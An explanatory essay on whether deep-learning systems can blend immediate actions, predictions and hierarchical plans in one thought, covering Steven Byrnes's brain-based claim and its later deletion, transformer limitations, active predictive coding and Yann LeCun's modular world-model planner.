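# Can deep-learning systems act, predict and plan in one thought process?

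## The claim, its origin and the terms it uses

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little to improve the network's outputs. Deep-learning systems now write software, steer robots and hold conversations. These tasks involve choosing actions, and a system should do them better if it can also predict the results of its actions and plan ahead. People appear to do all of this in a single train of thought. AI researchers disagree on whether any deep-learning system does the same, and on whether doing so would require a different design from today's language models.

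The question in this form comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the safety of future AI as a research fellow at Astera. In 2022 Byrnes began publishing *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, a series of fifteen posts on how people could safely use an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns and thinks on principles similar to the brain's. AGI here means a system that can figure things out and get things done roughly as adult humans can. The opening post, *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, described the ability to form thoughts, such as "I'm going to the store", which "blend together immediate actions, short-term predictions, long-term predictions, and flexible hierarchical plans". Byrnes placed these thoughts within a generative world model that supports causal, counterfactual and metacognitive reasoning. The ability seemed to Byrnes "mostly or totally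 absent" from the most popular machine-learning algorithms.

That is a lot for one sentence, and Byrnes did not define the items there. In their usual senses they are:

- **Immediate actions:** what the person or machine does right now.
- **Short-term predictions:** expectations about the next moment or so.
- **Long-term predictions:** expectations about the next hour, month or decade.
- **Flexible hierarchical plans:** plans whose large steps contain smaller steps, and which stay open to revision at every level.
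- **A generative world model:** learned knowledge of how things work that can produce situations, including ones that have never occurred, as well as recognise them. Causal reasoning uses it to work out what brings about what, and counterfactual reasoning to work out what would have happened otherwise. Metacognitive reasoning is reasoning about one's own thinking.

### Going to the store

Byrnes gave the example in only five words. In a fuller version, a woman is walking to the store late in the afternoon to buy milk for tomorrow's breakfast, and the road over the bridge turns out to be closed.

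| | On the way | At the closed road |
|---|---|---|
| The step she is taking now | Left foot off the kerb | She stops short and puts the foot back |
| What the next second should bring | Flat asphalt under the foot, a parked van sliding past on the right | The fence stays where it is, and no car comes from that side |
| What the next half hour should bring | At the store by 5:30, home before six | At the store by 5:50 at best, and it shuts at six |
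| The route | Over the bridge, then left at the church | Back to the corner and round by the footbridge |
| The purpose | Milk for breakfast | Still milk, unless the detour takes too long. Then a neighbour's milk, or toast |

Seeing the fence affects every row of the table, but not equally. She stops at once and needs a new route, while her purpose stays the same and guides which route she chooses. The purpose also affects the rows above it, up to the next step. If she decides that toast will do, she no longer needs the footbridge, and her next step is towards home.

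In between, she uses her world model. She reasons causally when she concludes that workers have dug up the bridge itself, so squeezing past the fence would not help. She reasons counterfactually when she realizes that she would have been at the store by now if she had gone through the park, which is worth remembering for next time. She reasons about her own knowledge when she notices that she is not sure the footbridge is open and looks it up before walking there.

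"Flexible" is perhaps the hardest requirement to meet in Byrnes's sentence. Someone who had memorised a list of turns would also have a plan with several steps, and even levels, but would not know what to do at the fence.

This describes what a person could report about the walk and leaves open what happens in the brain, about which Byrnes has his own theory. In psychology, Szpunar, Spreng and Schacter (2016) divide thinking about the future into simulation, prediction, intention and planning, and note that researchers had mostly studied these in isolation. We can't infer how many mechanisms the brain uses from these four names or from the single phrase "I'm going to the store".

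### Acting, predicting and planning in machines

For machines, the same words have fairly exact meanings. *Action selection* is choosing what to do now. In the simplest case, a network maps the current situation *s* to an action *a* without predicting anything. A thermostat selects actions in this sense.

A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what happens next, often given an action that the system might take. In symbols, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*), where *f* is the model, *s* is the current situation, *a* is the action and *s′* is the next situation. The situation is often represented as a *latent state*, meaning numbers inside a network that people cannot directly read, rather than as a picture or a description.

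*Planning* is choosing actions by comparing their predicted consequences. With a world model *f*, a planner can predict the results of a sequence of actions one step at a time, add up how good those results are, do the same for other sequences, and then carry out the best one. The number of steps or length of time it looks ahead is its *horizon*, a term that also applies to predictions.

This definition is narrower than the one in psychology. Szpunar and colleagues define planning as identifying and organising the steps that lead to a goal, so writing out "leave the house, cross the bridge, turn left" counts as planning. Under the narrower definition, it counts only if the writer weighed that route against an alternative. The difference matters for language models because they easily produce orderly lists of steps.

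The computation needed to compare sequences grows quickly with the length of the plan. With ten possible actions at each step, a twenty-step plan has 10²⁰ candidates, far too many to try. The usual solution is *hierarchical planning*, which means planning at several levels of detail at once. Each step of a coarse plan becomes an intermediate goal, or *subgoal*, for a finer plan. If a coarse plan divides the twenty steps into four stretches of five, each stretch has 10⁵ candidates, so there are 400,000 in all. Finding good subgoals takes additional computation. A *flat planner* works at only one timescale.

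The drawback of this saving is that a finer level with the subgoal "cross the bridge" will keep searching for a way across a closed bridge unless information about the closure reaches the level above and the coarse plan changes. A machine can therefore plan hierarchically and still lack the flexibility Byrnes describes.

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that it collects more reward in future. *Model-free* reinforcement learning does this without an explicit world model, while *model-based* reinforcement learning uses one to plan. On the way to the store, a model-free learner would have a strong tendency to head for the bridge, because doing so has always led to reward. Once the bridge closes, the learner has to unlearn that tendency through failed attempts. A model-based learner can change one fact in its model and work out a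 new route before taking another step.

That contrast is clearest for small systems with narrow experience. A model-free learner whose training included thousands of closed roads may turn round at the fence as quickly as a planner. An observer can't tell from this behaviour whether it has learned a rule for fences or whether its network has come to predict and compare outcomes internally because doing so earned reward.

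### What Byrnes counted as missing

Byrnes wrote the sentence in reply to an objection, namely that brains already work on basically the same principles as today's popular machine-learning algorithms. His answer was that those algorithms are a very mixed group. He saw hardly any overlap between the safety problems of brain-like AGI and those of AGI built from large language models. With one family of model-based reinforcement learning, called actor-critic, he saw a good deal. (An actor-critic system has one part that picks actions and another that estimates how well things are going.)

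*What's the problem & Why work on it now?* then sorts the ingredients of brain-like intelligence by how common they are in machine learning. Some are in every popular algorithm, such as a learning algorithm and distributed representations, in which a concept is a pattern across many units rather than a single labelled slot. Reinforcement learning, predictive learning (training a system to predict parts of its own data) and explicit planning are in only some algorithms. The blended thought is the paper's only example of an ingredient that is mostly or totally absent.

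Byrnes accepted from the start that machines can plan explicitly. He held that the parts exist, but not in combination, so neither a chess program that searches through future moves nor a network that predicts the next frames of a video is a counterexample to his claim. He wrote cautiously that the ingredient "seems" absent, "mostly or totally", from the "most popular" algorithms, which leaves room for an obscure system that has it and for a popular one that has a little of it. He offered no supporting experiment and no test that would settle the matter. The sentence's modest purpose in the post was to show that brain-like AGI is a specific thing that may or may not come about, whatever happens to AI of the current kind.

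This way of classifying algorithms has become dated since 2022. Predictive learning and reinforcement learning were then examples of ingredients found in some algorithms but not others, but the leading language models are now trained with both.

### Language models and the deleted sentence

A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict text and is then usually trained further with reinforcement learning. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The network produces each token in one *forward pass*, a single run from input to output, and the token is then added to the input for the next pass. A forward pass in a standard language model has a fixed number of stages, so the model cannot run more stages for a harder token, but it can write more tokens before answering.

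A *chain of thought* is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before or between its actions. An *agent* is a system that acts repeatedly and sees the results of its actions, such as a language model that can run programs or search the web and read the output. Manning's *Agent reasoning and planning*, a handbook chapter for programmers, starts from a language model's ability to break a problem into smaller tasks and arrange them into a plan. It recommends chain of thought partly because visible steps make mistakes easier to find. It also warns that developers often still have to guide the reasoning, in which case the developer does some of the finished agent's planning.

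"Planning" has a less settled meaning for such a model than the handbook vocabulary suggests. *Axes of planning in LLMs*, a review on the forum LessWrong, lists several ways the meaning varies. One is the horizon, since a model's internal state might carry information about only the next token, or about the next phrase, the next paragraph or the whole output. Another essay, *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning?*, considers whether a language model can plan over a world model, and suggests that the need to write each intermediate state into its chain of thought might be a bottleneck. It concludes that models up to OpenAI's o1 probably could not plan this way for more than a trivial number of steps, but those systems are about two years old. The suspected bottleneck is of more lasting interest because it bears on whether a model carrying out a plan holds that plan in its latent states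 or in its written chain of thought.

In 2026 a reader briefly raised this problem in a comment under Byrnes's post, suggesting that chain-of-thought planning in an agent driven by a language model might qualify as the supposedly missing ability, and asking whether Byrnes agreed. Byrnes thanked the reader and replied that he had just deleted the whole passage. He said he still believed that something like it was true, but that "it would take some work to pin down" and the post did not much need it.

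Byrnes set the old and new wording side by side. In the new version, he removed the three-way sorting and wrote that some of his assumptions about brain-like AGI also hold for some existing algorithms, but that the complete package, with all its parts and interconnections, is a "yet-to-be-invented AI architecture".

Byrnes very probably made the edit in March 2026. In his only changelog entry for that month, he says he made his reply to the first objection more concise, and the sentence was in that reply. The July 2024 revision of the post still has the sentence, and its list of changes includes none to this passage, so the wording most likely goes back to 2022.

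The replacement is a different claim that is harder to refute. One clear case of a popular algorithm forming blended thoughts would have badly damaged the old claim, but the new one could still be true despite any number of such cases, since an algorithm might have that ability and lack other parts of the package. Byrnes thus neither conceded the reader's point nor answered it. Whether written reasoning qualifies remains open and depends heavily on how one interprets the old sentence's requirements.

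### Three readings of "one thought process"

The strictest interpretation, the *one-state reading*, requires act, prediction and plan to be parts of one internal state, so that a change in one changes the others. For the walker at the fence, one pattern of activity would encode her step, her expectation and her route, so learning that the bridge is shut would change all three together, instead of the information passing from a perceiving part to a planning part and then to her legs. A researcher could test a network for this by altering the numbers that encode its plan and checking whether its predictions and next action change to match.

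The *one-network reading* is looser. A single trained network must do all three jobs, but it may do them in successive steps. For example, a language model might write that the bridge is shut, then write a new route, and then issue the command to turn round, using the same network over many forward passes.

On the *one-system reading*, several connected components may act, predict and plan together. For example, a delivery robot might use one network to interpret the camera image, a conventional program to compute routes, and another network to move the wheels. If a fence in the image changes the route, and the new route changes how the wheels move, the robot as a whole has acted, predicted and planned, though no single component has done all three.

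Byrnes seems to have meant something close to the strict reading, since things that "blend together" inside one world model sound like aspects of a single state. But he also wrote in the same post that if deep networks turned out to be incapable of something important for intelligence, somebody would probably "glue together" a network and other components that could do it. He expected a "pointless semantic debate" over whether the result still counted as AI of the present kind. That question may well be pointless for AI safety, which was his subject, but it matters for the claim about blended thoughts, because a glued-together system could satisfy the one-system reading and fail the other two.

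The readings are nested because a state belongs to a network and a network belongs to a system. The one-state reading is the strictest and the one-system reading the loosest, so a machine that passes on one reading also passes on any looser one but may fail on a stricter one. The readings also need different evidence. An agent that finishes a long and complicated job shows that the system as a whole can act, predict and plan, but showing that the three share a state takes measurements inside the network. Even people may not always pass the strictest test, since a reflex can steady someone who stumbles on the way to the store before they have any thought about the store.

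Researchers hold three positions on these questions. Byrnes argues that the blended thought comes from the particular way the human brain learns and plans, and that popular machine-learning algorithms, especially language models, still have nothing close to it. A second group wants to build the ability in by giving a machine a learned world model and a planner that searches through it, preferably at several levels of detail. A third group expects language models to learn the ability from enough data, computing power and reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner.

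## The case from the brain: one model that acts, predicts and plans

Byrnes bases his claim about machines on a theory of the human brain. In this theory, the walker's next step, the asphalt she expects under her foot and her route to the milk are all predictions of one learned model, produced by one kind of search. Byrnes described the theory in 2020 in *My computational framework for the brain*, which is mostly about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain where he thinks beliefs, goals and plans are located. He wrote that he was describing the theory without trying to prove it, and in 2022 he added a notice of corrections and retractions. His later work keeps the core idea and explains in more detail how the brain tells good thoughts from bad ones.

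### Perception and planning as one search

In this theory, a *generative model* is a piece of learned knowledge that predicts what the senses will pick up. *Analysis by synthesis* means making sense of an input by searching for the generative model that predicts it best. Another 2020 post by Byrnes, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, gives a small example. Most networks that recognise handwritten digits go straight from the pixels to an answer. One unusual program has ten generative models, one per digit, and picks the one that best accounts for the image. Its mistakes look more like human mistakes.

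In symbols, the search is for the model *m* that maximizes *P*(*x* | *m*) × *P*(*m*), where *x* is the input. The first factor is how strongly the model predicts the input, and the second is how plausible the model was beforehand. The cortex would have far more than ten models to choose from, so Byrnes supposes that many small ones are active at once and strengthen or weaken each other until a consistent set remains. This can take a while. Someone looking for a camouflaged animal in a photograph may stare for a minute before suddenly seeing it.

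*Planning by probabilistic inference* applies the same search to one's own behaviour. The planner treats its future actions as unknowns, just like tomorrow's weather, assumes that it will reach the goal, and works out which actions are most likely on that assumption:

*P*(*a* | goal) ∝ *P*(goal | *a*) × *P*(*a*)

Suppose the walker takes the bridge nine times out of ten and the footbridge otherwise. Now the bridge is closed, so heading for it gives her a 1% chance of getting milk by six, against 80% for the footbridge. Multiplying how often she takes each route by its chance of success gives 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for the bridge and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the footbridge. Given that she gets milk by six, the odds are about nine to one that she goes by the footbridge, even though she usually takes the bridge.

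Byrnes's version is looser than these formulas, and he doubts that brains literally do the arithmetic. He proposes that the cortex favours generative models that have been predicting correctly, and also those that predict more reward to come. He argues that evidence nearly always outweighs reward when it can settle the question, so a walker who sees a fence won't believe the road is open, even if she would like it to be. But "I'll turn left" and "I'll turn right" will each come true if she adopts it, so evidence can't decide between them and reward does. He accepts that the preference for reward still causes some wishful thinking, and thinks this fits how people behave.

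### How a prediction moves a muscle

If an action is a prediction that comes true because the brain makes it, a motor command can be the same kind of signal as any other prediction. In Byrnes's example, the cortex has numbered input and output lines. It might predict that input line 2433 will be active, with probability 0.6, and that output line 185492 will be active, with probability 0.98. The input prediction can turn out to be wrong, but the output prediction makes itself true, because the signal that carries it is also the signal sent down the output line to contract the muscle.

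He thinks a prediction of how a moving arm will feel and the command that moves it are the same signal only in some cases, in some parts of the cortex, and after a lot of learning.

Generative models also combine. Someone who has never seen a purple jar can imagine one by activating the models for "purple" and "jar" together, because the two make compatible predictions. The models for "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other, so they don't form a combined model. Some combinations are hierarchical. For example, the model for the number 85 predicts an 8 beside a 5, and the model for the 8 predicts certain curves. Other combinations have no hierarchy, such as "bird" and "flying", which each make the other somewhat more likely. Models can also run in sequence, with one large model predicting that *X* will happen and then *Y*.

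Sequences of this kind are plans. "I'm going to the store" would be a large model that predicts "I cross the footbridge" followed by "I walk up to the shop". Each of these predicts smaller events, down to the feel of the asphalt and the output lines to the left leg. News that the footbridge is shut contradicts one part of the sequence and so weakens everything that depends on it, in both directions. The walker can form a new plan without practice by assembling pieces she already has. If this is how people think, a single thought contains an action, predictions at several time horizons and a flexible hierarchical plan, as the one-state reading requires.

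### Which thoughts survive

The cortex starts out knowing nothing, according to Byrnes, and so it has no goals of its own. A person who has just lost a large bet to a loan shark should feel bad about it, but evolution could not have built in a circuit that recognises loan sharks. Other parts of the brain have to assess thoughts whose content they cannot represent. Byrnes's solution is a loop:

1. The cortex settles on a thought, which for Byrnes is roughly whatever the cortex is doing at that moment. The senses and the world model limit the choice. Someone at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't think that it is happening.
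2. Hundreds or thousands of small learned predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, take the thought as input. Each forecasts one simple signal, such as a sweet taste or goosebumps, and the forecasts together form a scorecard.
3. The hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are mostly innate, combine the scorecard with information of their own, such as pain or hunger. The result includes a *valence*, a single value for how good the thought is overall.
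4. If the valence is negative, the cortex drops the thought and produces another. If it is positive, the thought grows stronger, starts to control the muscles and brings up further thoughts.
5. Later events correct both the predictors and the world model.

In the language of reinforcement learning, the cortex is both the actor and the world model, and the predictors are the critic. The loop needs no separate planning program. In Byrnes's example, a slice of *prinsesstårta*, a Swedish cream cake, tastes better than his predictors forecast. They adjust, and every later thought that involves eating the cake gets a somewhat higher valence. The increase is small for idle musing about the cake, larger for thinking of a possible way to get it, and larger still for deciding to call the bakery. Since the cortex keeps the thoughts that score higher, it tends to move from daydreaming about the cake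 to calling the bakery.

A reader objected that this should produce a lot of daydreaming, because vividly imagining the cake surely activates the idea of eating it more strongly than looking up a cash machine on the way to buy eggs does. Yet only the errand helps to get the cake made. Byrnes replied that people can tell a workable plan from a fantasy, so some signal in the cortex must mark the difference, and the predictors would learn early in life to use it. He takes no position on what the signal is. This is a considerable gap, because a theory of planning should explain what makes a thought a plan.

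### Why one thought follows another

Byrnes holds that the brain compares rival plans mainly by thinking of them in turn. He imagines a fish swimming left through a kelp forest, towards its cave, when it notices a path on the right to a reef where it often feeds. For perhaps a quarter of a second, its thought becomes "I am swimming right and going to the reef". If this thought has a lower valence than the old one, the old one returns and the fish carries on, perhaps with a slight twitch to the right. If the valence is higher, the new thought stays and the fish turns.

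The brain can't hold two thoughts at once because each is a pattern across practically the whole cortex, and the two patterns need the same neurons. Byrnes compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple memory network that can store many patterns but settles into only one at a time. He allows for some parallel competition while a thought is forming. In lampreys, for instance, separate brain loops for hunting, fleeing and holding on to a rock compete for the muscles. But he thinks one candidate has to win before any of them gets very far.

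If planning means comparing predicted consequences, it takes more than one thought even in Byrnes's theory, which complicates the one-state reading. The thought "I'm going to the store" contains an action, some predictions and a route, but weighing it against "I'll have toast" takes at least two thoughts, and parts of the brain outside the cortex help to evaluate them. So it would be unfair to fail a machine merely for considering its options one after another.

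### The 2020 argument about transformers

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, Byrnes tried to show that language models work differently from the brain, which a theory of the brain doesn't show by itself. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 96 layers. Byrnes labelled the post "very low confidence" and almost deleted it instead of publishing it.

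He began with a generous guess, that GPT-3 had learned to imitate the brain's way of searching through generative models. One layer might do roughly what one round of mutual strengthening and weakening does in the cortex. This would explain why GPT-3 seemed to have human-like concepts and to combine them as people do. But he expected an imitation to fall short of the original in several ways:

- It would work only within the range of its training data and might fail strangely outside it. Byrnes was not too sure of this one.
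- Its depth is fixed. If the layers reproduce the first 100 milliseconds or so of a person's search, the model never gets any further, whereas a person can go on staring at the puzzle.
- It needs more examples. A transformer could learn many other kinds of computation, so it takes more data to arrive at this one. Byrnes was confident that a future GPT could learn a physics concept such as quantum capacitance from a mass of text that used it. He was sceptical that one good explanation in the training data would be enough, and more sceptical that the model could invent the concept.

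Byrnes also argued that a network that learned to search might do so very inefficiently. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero looks ahead with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method its engineers coded by hand, which samples possible continuations of a game and focuses on the promising ones. Byrnes guessed that if an ordinary recurrent network (one that feeds its state back into itself) somehow learned tree search, it would have to use parallel hardware to emulate a computer that works one step at a time, then use that emulated computer to emulate a parallel search. The result might be a million times less efficient than the engineers' version.

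After a discussion with the commenter gwern, Byrnes conceded that he should have made this point about particular network designs, not deep networks in general. In 2023 he added a notice at the top of the post telling readers not to assume that he still agreed with all or even most of it. He did not go through the post point by point, so any one of these arguments needs checking before it is cited as his current view.

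The tree-search argument probably matters least for the question of blended thoughts. Even if the factor of a million is right, it shows only that a network is poorly suited to running that algorithm. A network could learn a way to plan that takes less computation, and engineers can attach a search program to it, as Byrnes noted. The point about depth holds for a single forward pass, but a chain of thought gives a model many passes. The argument about new concepts has held up better, and Byrnes has since developed it.

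### Byrnes's position in 2026

The newer version appears in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a March 2026 post whose main point is that copying a learner's behaviour does not reproduce its learning. In the discussion below the post, Byrnes proposes a thought experiment in which someone trains a language model on text that excludes all linear algebra and everything that depends on it. They then put linear algebra textbooks into the model's input and set it hard problems that the books don't answer directly.

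Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail. The ideas build on each other, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication, but the model has only one forward pass to get from unintelligible sentences to a useful next token. It starts the next pass with the same weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and any notes it has written are just more text to interpret with those weights. A student with the same books would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so she would later understand notes that had meant nothing to her before.

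One commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that tokens carry results from the last layers back to the first, so a well-chosen explanation could let the next pass start with an idea that the previous pass needed all its layers to reach. Reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit it. Byrnes doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass. Nobody had run the experiment when he wrote, and both sides were arguing from intuition and from how transformers work.

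Even if Byrnes is right, the experiment is about learning new concepts, and the walk to the store requires none. A language model could be unable to learn linear algebra from its input and still combine actions, predictions and plans when dealing with familiar things. Byrnes warned readers not to conclude from the post that language models are dumb or can't scale to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

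Some of Byrnes's supporting evidence is also out of date. In March he wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models, despite their achievements, had not come up with useful new conceptual frames. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November AI systems helped to prove the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis, with a machine-verified proof, and to separate major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. Byrnes could still be right about concepts, because a proof of an old conjecture doesn't have to contain a new one. But if AI systems do have this limit, it hasn't stopped them from helping to produce results that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

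More broadly, he thinks superintelligence will come from a different, brain-like kind of AI, not from larger language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he estimated that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. In June 2026 he restated his view but withdrew the word "plateau", which he had used in 2023. He now says language models may keep getting better at some things but will always be bad at others that matter a great deal. He compares them to chess engines, which improve with every version but still aren't going to take over the world.

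He means this to cover language models with much more reinforcement learning, which he now counts as LLMs. He expects them to remain worse than people at the research needed to invent a new kind of AI. He has written about parts of this in scattered posts and comments, but he has never published a full case for any of it and doesn't plan to. The deleted sentence about blended thoughts seems to be one of those parts, so it is supported by a theory of the brain and several partial arguments about transformers, but not by a complete argument connecting the two.

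People also disagree about which part of the brain language models lack. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* who had worked on models of the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, expected the main gap to be that language models have nothing like those deeper areas. If so, the cortex-like part may already exist, and AGI might be a language model with added components. Such a system could satisfy the one-system reading without any new way of forming thoughts.

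### A second proposal from neuroscience

Rao, Sathish and colleagues (2025), like Byrnes, argue from the brain. Their paper, *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI*, starts from *predictive coding*, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its inputs and uses the errors to correct itself. Language models learn in a similar way, but Rao and colleagues argue that the models lack three other things found in current versions of the theory: close integration of actions with the predictive model, a hierarchical structure of reusable parts, and *episodic memory* (memory of particular events).

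They propose an alternative, *active predictive coding*, in which every area of the cortex computes two functions. One is a world model, *f*, and the other is a *policy*, π, which picks an action for the current situation. Each function's output feeds into the other, so the area can produce a sequence of actions and expected results, either to track real behaviour or to simulate it in advance.

The hierarchy comes from stacking these pairs. A state at one level generates the function *f* for the level below, and an action generates the lower level's policy. Rao and colleagues also use the example of a trip to the grocery store, in their case for avocados. The action "drive to the store" would set up a policy for driving and a model of how the road responds. Both run until the driver arrives, runs out of time or meets an error that the lower level can't resolve. Control then returns to the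 higher level, which chooses a new action. Episodic memory, at the top of the hierarchy, keeps the overall goal available while the lower levels run.

Rao and colleagues wrote a perspective article, with no new experiments. They cite earlier programs that used active predictive coding to recognise objects from their parts and to find routes through maze-like buildings by hierarchical planning. These programs show that the scheme can work on small problems. Rao and colleagues also propose, but do not test, a larger design in which a language model is one component of such a hierarchy or is connected to one from outside. They suggest that this design would use less energy and cope better with new combinations of familiar parts.

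Rao and colleagues offer mixed evidence against language models. They point to poor results on planning benchmarks and failures on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, but these results date from 2025 or earlier and concern models that have since been replaced. They also say that language models have no actions in the formal sense, but grant that each token or tool call can be treated as a "pseudo-action". Given that concession, the remaining disagreement is mostly about whether acting and predicting should share one stream of tokens. Rao and colleagues think they should not. In their earlier work, keeping the world model separate from the policy made the world model easier to reuse for new tasks.

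They disagree with Byrnes on the central point. He treats an action as one more prediction of the same model, while they want two functions that exchange results. Their design easily meets the one-system reading, and it meets the one-network reading if a single network contains both functions. Whether it meets the one-state reading depends on how closely the two functions are coupled.

### Does the brain work this way?

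The most direct evidence for blending comes from mice. Rao and colleagues describe recordings across the cortex in which nearly every area, including those traditionally labelled sensory, reflected what the animal was about to do. Twenty-five milliseconds before a movement began, researchers could decode it from most of the regions they imaged. This rules out a division in which some areas only perceive and others only act. It doesn't establish a common origin, though, because the brain's motor regions also send out copies of their commands. A separate controller that broadcast its decisions would produce much the same activity.

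As evidence that brains compare thoughts in sequence, Byrnes cites Johnson and Redish (2007), who recorded from the hippocampus of rats at a choice point in a maze. Hippocampal cells are active in particular places, so the recordings reveal which location the brain is representing. When the rats paused, the represented location moved ahead of them, down one arm and then down the other. This closely resembles the example of the imaginary fish, but the recordings don't show whether the same pattern also contained the value of each arm or the movement needed to enter it.

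Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) proposed a mathematical model in which two systems can control behaviour, a model-based one in the prefrontal cortex and a model-free one in the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex. Whichever system is less uncertain takes control. They used the model to explain experiments in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and the experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness. After moderate training, the rat presses less, but after long training it often keeps pressing. Damage to one part of the striatum can make even long-trained rats sensitive to the change in the food's value again.

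If they are right, much everyday action doesn't come from blended thoughts. People sometimes drive to work out of habit on a day off. The walker may likewise head towards the bridge out of habit, while her knowledge that it is shut is held in another system.

Later evidence suggests the separation is less clear. In 2011 Daw and other colleagues scanned people's brains during a task that distinguishes the two kinds of learning, and found signs of both in the same signal from the striatum. Byrnes's theory can also accommodate habits, as thoughts that score well because they always have. He acknowledges that the boundary between learning from reward and planning is unusually complicated in the brain. To decide between one model and several controllers, an experimenter would need to change an animal's plan directly and see whether its expectations and movements changed too. In the mouse and rat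 studies, researchers only recorded brain activity. Their results support Byrnes's claims that action signals are spread across the brain and that options are imagined in turn, but leave open whether one state contains the whole thought.

### Birds and aeroplanes

Even if Byrnes is right about people, it doesn't follow that a machine needs blended thoughts to be equally capable. He discusses the general problem in *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?*, using the Wright brothers as an example. They took a great deal from large soaring birds, left out the flapping, borrowed propellers from airships and added ideas of their own. Someone who had studied birds beforehand would have struggled to guess which features an aeroplane would share.

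To count blending as one of the essential features, we would have to show that machines without it fail at something important or succeed only with great difficulty. The closed-road example suggests that the important ability might be passing information both ways between the control of individual steps and the choice of route. A single shared model would do this automatically. But Rao and colleagues' design, which keeps action and prediction in separate functions, also returns control to the higher level when the lower level can't resolve an error. So, at least in theory, a walker could get past the fence without blending.

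## The case for built-in planning with a learned world model

If a machine with separate parts for acting and predicting could get past the fence, engineers can try to build one. The best-known advocate of this approach is Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. Like Byrnes, LeCun thinks language models lack something essential to human intelligence and won't acquire it by getting bigger. But his alternative is itself a deep-learning system, which learns a world model and searches through the actions it could take. He could therefore accept Byrnes's sentence about the "most popular" algorithms and still reject any claim that deep learning as a whole can't supply the missing ability.

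*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a machine with six modules. Each module is differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change in its input would alter its output. Deep learning depends on this property for training, and LeCun also uses it for planning. He wrote that others had already proposed almost all of the ideas, and he wanted to assemble them into a whole. Control engineers have planned with predictive models for decades, and Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture brought the approach to reinforcement learning in 1991.

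### The six modules

| Module | What it does | On the walk to the store |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world from the senses | Detects the fence |
| World model | Fills in what the senses miss and predicts what proposed actions would lead to | Predicts a dead end at the bridge and a clear path at the footbridge |
| Cost | Gives each state a single number for how bad it is | Gives a high number to an evening without milk |
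| Actor | Proposes sequences of actions, improves them and carries out the start of the best one | Tries out routes, then turns her round |
| Short-term memory | Stores past, present and predicted states with their costs | Keeps the fact that the bridge is shut |
| Configurator | Sets up the other five for the task at hand | Makes milk the current goal |

The cost module has two parts. Designers fix the *intrinsic cost*, which covers things like pain, hunger or a low battery, and learning cannot change it. The *critic* learns to predict the intrinsic cost that a state will lead to later. It trains on pairs from memory of an earlier state and the cost that followed it. Byrnes's theory has a similar division between innate circuits and learned predictors.

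### Reacting and planning

LeCun gives the machine two ways to act, and compares them with the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. In *Mode 1*, part of the actor maps the current state directly to an action, without using the world model or the cost. In *Mode 2*, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the states that would follow, the cost module adds up how bad they are, and the actor changes the sequence to lower the total. In symbols, the machine has to solve this problem:

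The planner chooses the actions *a*ₜ, for *t* = 0 to *T* − 1, that minimise the sum of *C*(*s*ₜ) for *t* = 1 to *T*, where *s*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

Here *f* is the world model, *C* is the cost and *T* is the horizon. If the actions are continuous, such as the angle of a steering wheel, the machine can use the derivative of the cost to improve them instead of trying actions at random. For example, suppose a robot on a straight track starts at 0 and should be at 6 after two moves. Its world model is *f*(*s*, *a*) = *s* + *a*, and the cost is the squared distance from 6 at the end. Two moves of length 1 take it to 2, where the cost is 16. The derivative of the cost with respect to each move is −8, so longer moves would lower the cost. Lengthening each move by a tenth of 8 makes both moves 1.8 and the cost 5.76. Another round makes them 2.28 and the cost about 2.1. Further rounds approach two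 moves of length 3, where the cost is zero. For choices such as left or right, where small changes are impossible, LeCun suggests other methods, including tree search.

The machine then carries out only the first action or first few actions, observes the world again and makes a new plan. If it finds a bridge fenced off, it can adjust, because the next plan starts from a state that includes the fence.

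Mode 2 takes a lot of computation, and LeCun's machine has only one world model to run it on, so it can plan only one complicated task at a time. He thinks people have the same limitation. But the machine can train its Mode 1 network to reproduce the actions Mode 2 found, much as a learner driver stops having to think about each gear change.

Real situations also have more than one possible outcome. LeCun adds an unknown, *z*, to the world model to represent what the machine can't work out from the information it has, such as whether the car ahead will turn left or right. If every step has two possible outcomes, a single twenty-step plan has 2²⁰ possible futures, or about a million. The machine would have to sample some of them and discard unlikely ones early.

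LeCun sees no conceptual difference between an action and an unknown like *z*, since the actor has to search over the possible values of both. This brings him closer to Byrnes than the list of modules suggests, because Byrnes also thinks the brain treats its own future actions as unknowns and fills them in by search. But Byrnes thinks the cortex is both the world model and the actor, while LeCun separates them. LeCun's design clearly meets the one-system reading, and its plan ties actions to predictions, because changing either the goal or the state changes both the actions and the predictions. Whether the design counts as one network depends largely on where one draws the boundary.

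Keeping the goal in a separate cost function lets designers change it without retraining the system. They can also add *guardrail* costs for harmful states. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a talk at ETH Zurich, said that nobody could jailbreak such a machine, meaning trick it into ignoring its safety rules. That seems too strong, because a guardrail can only penalise harm that the world model predicts, and an error in the model could still get someone hurt.

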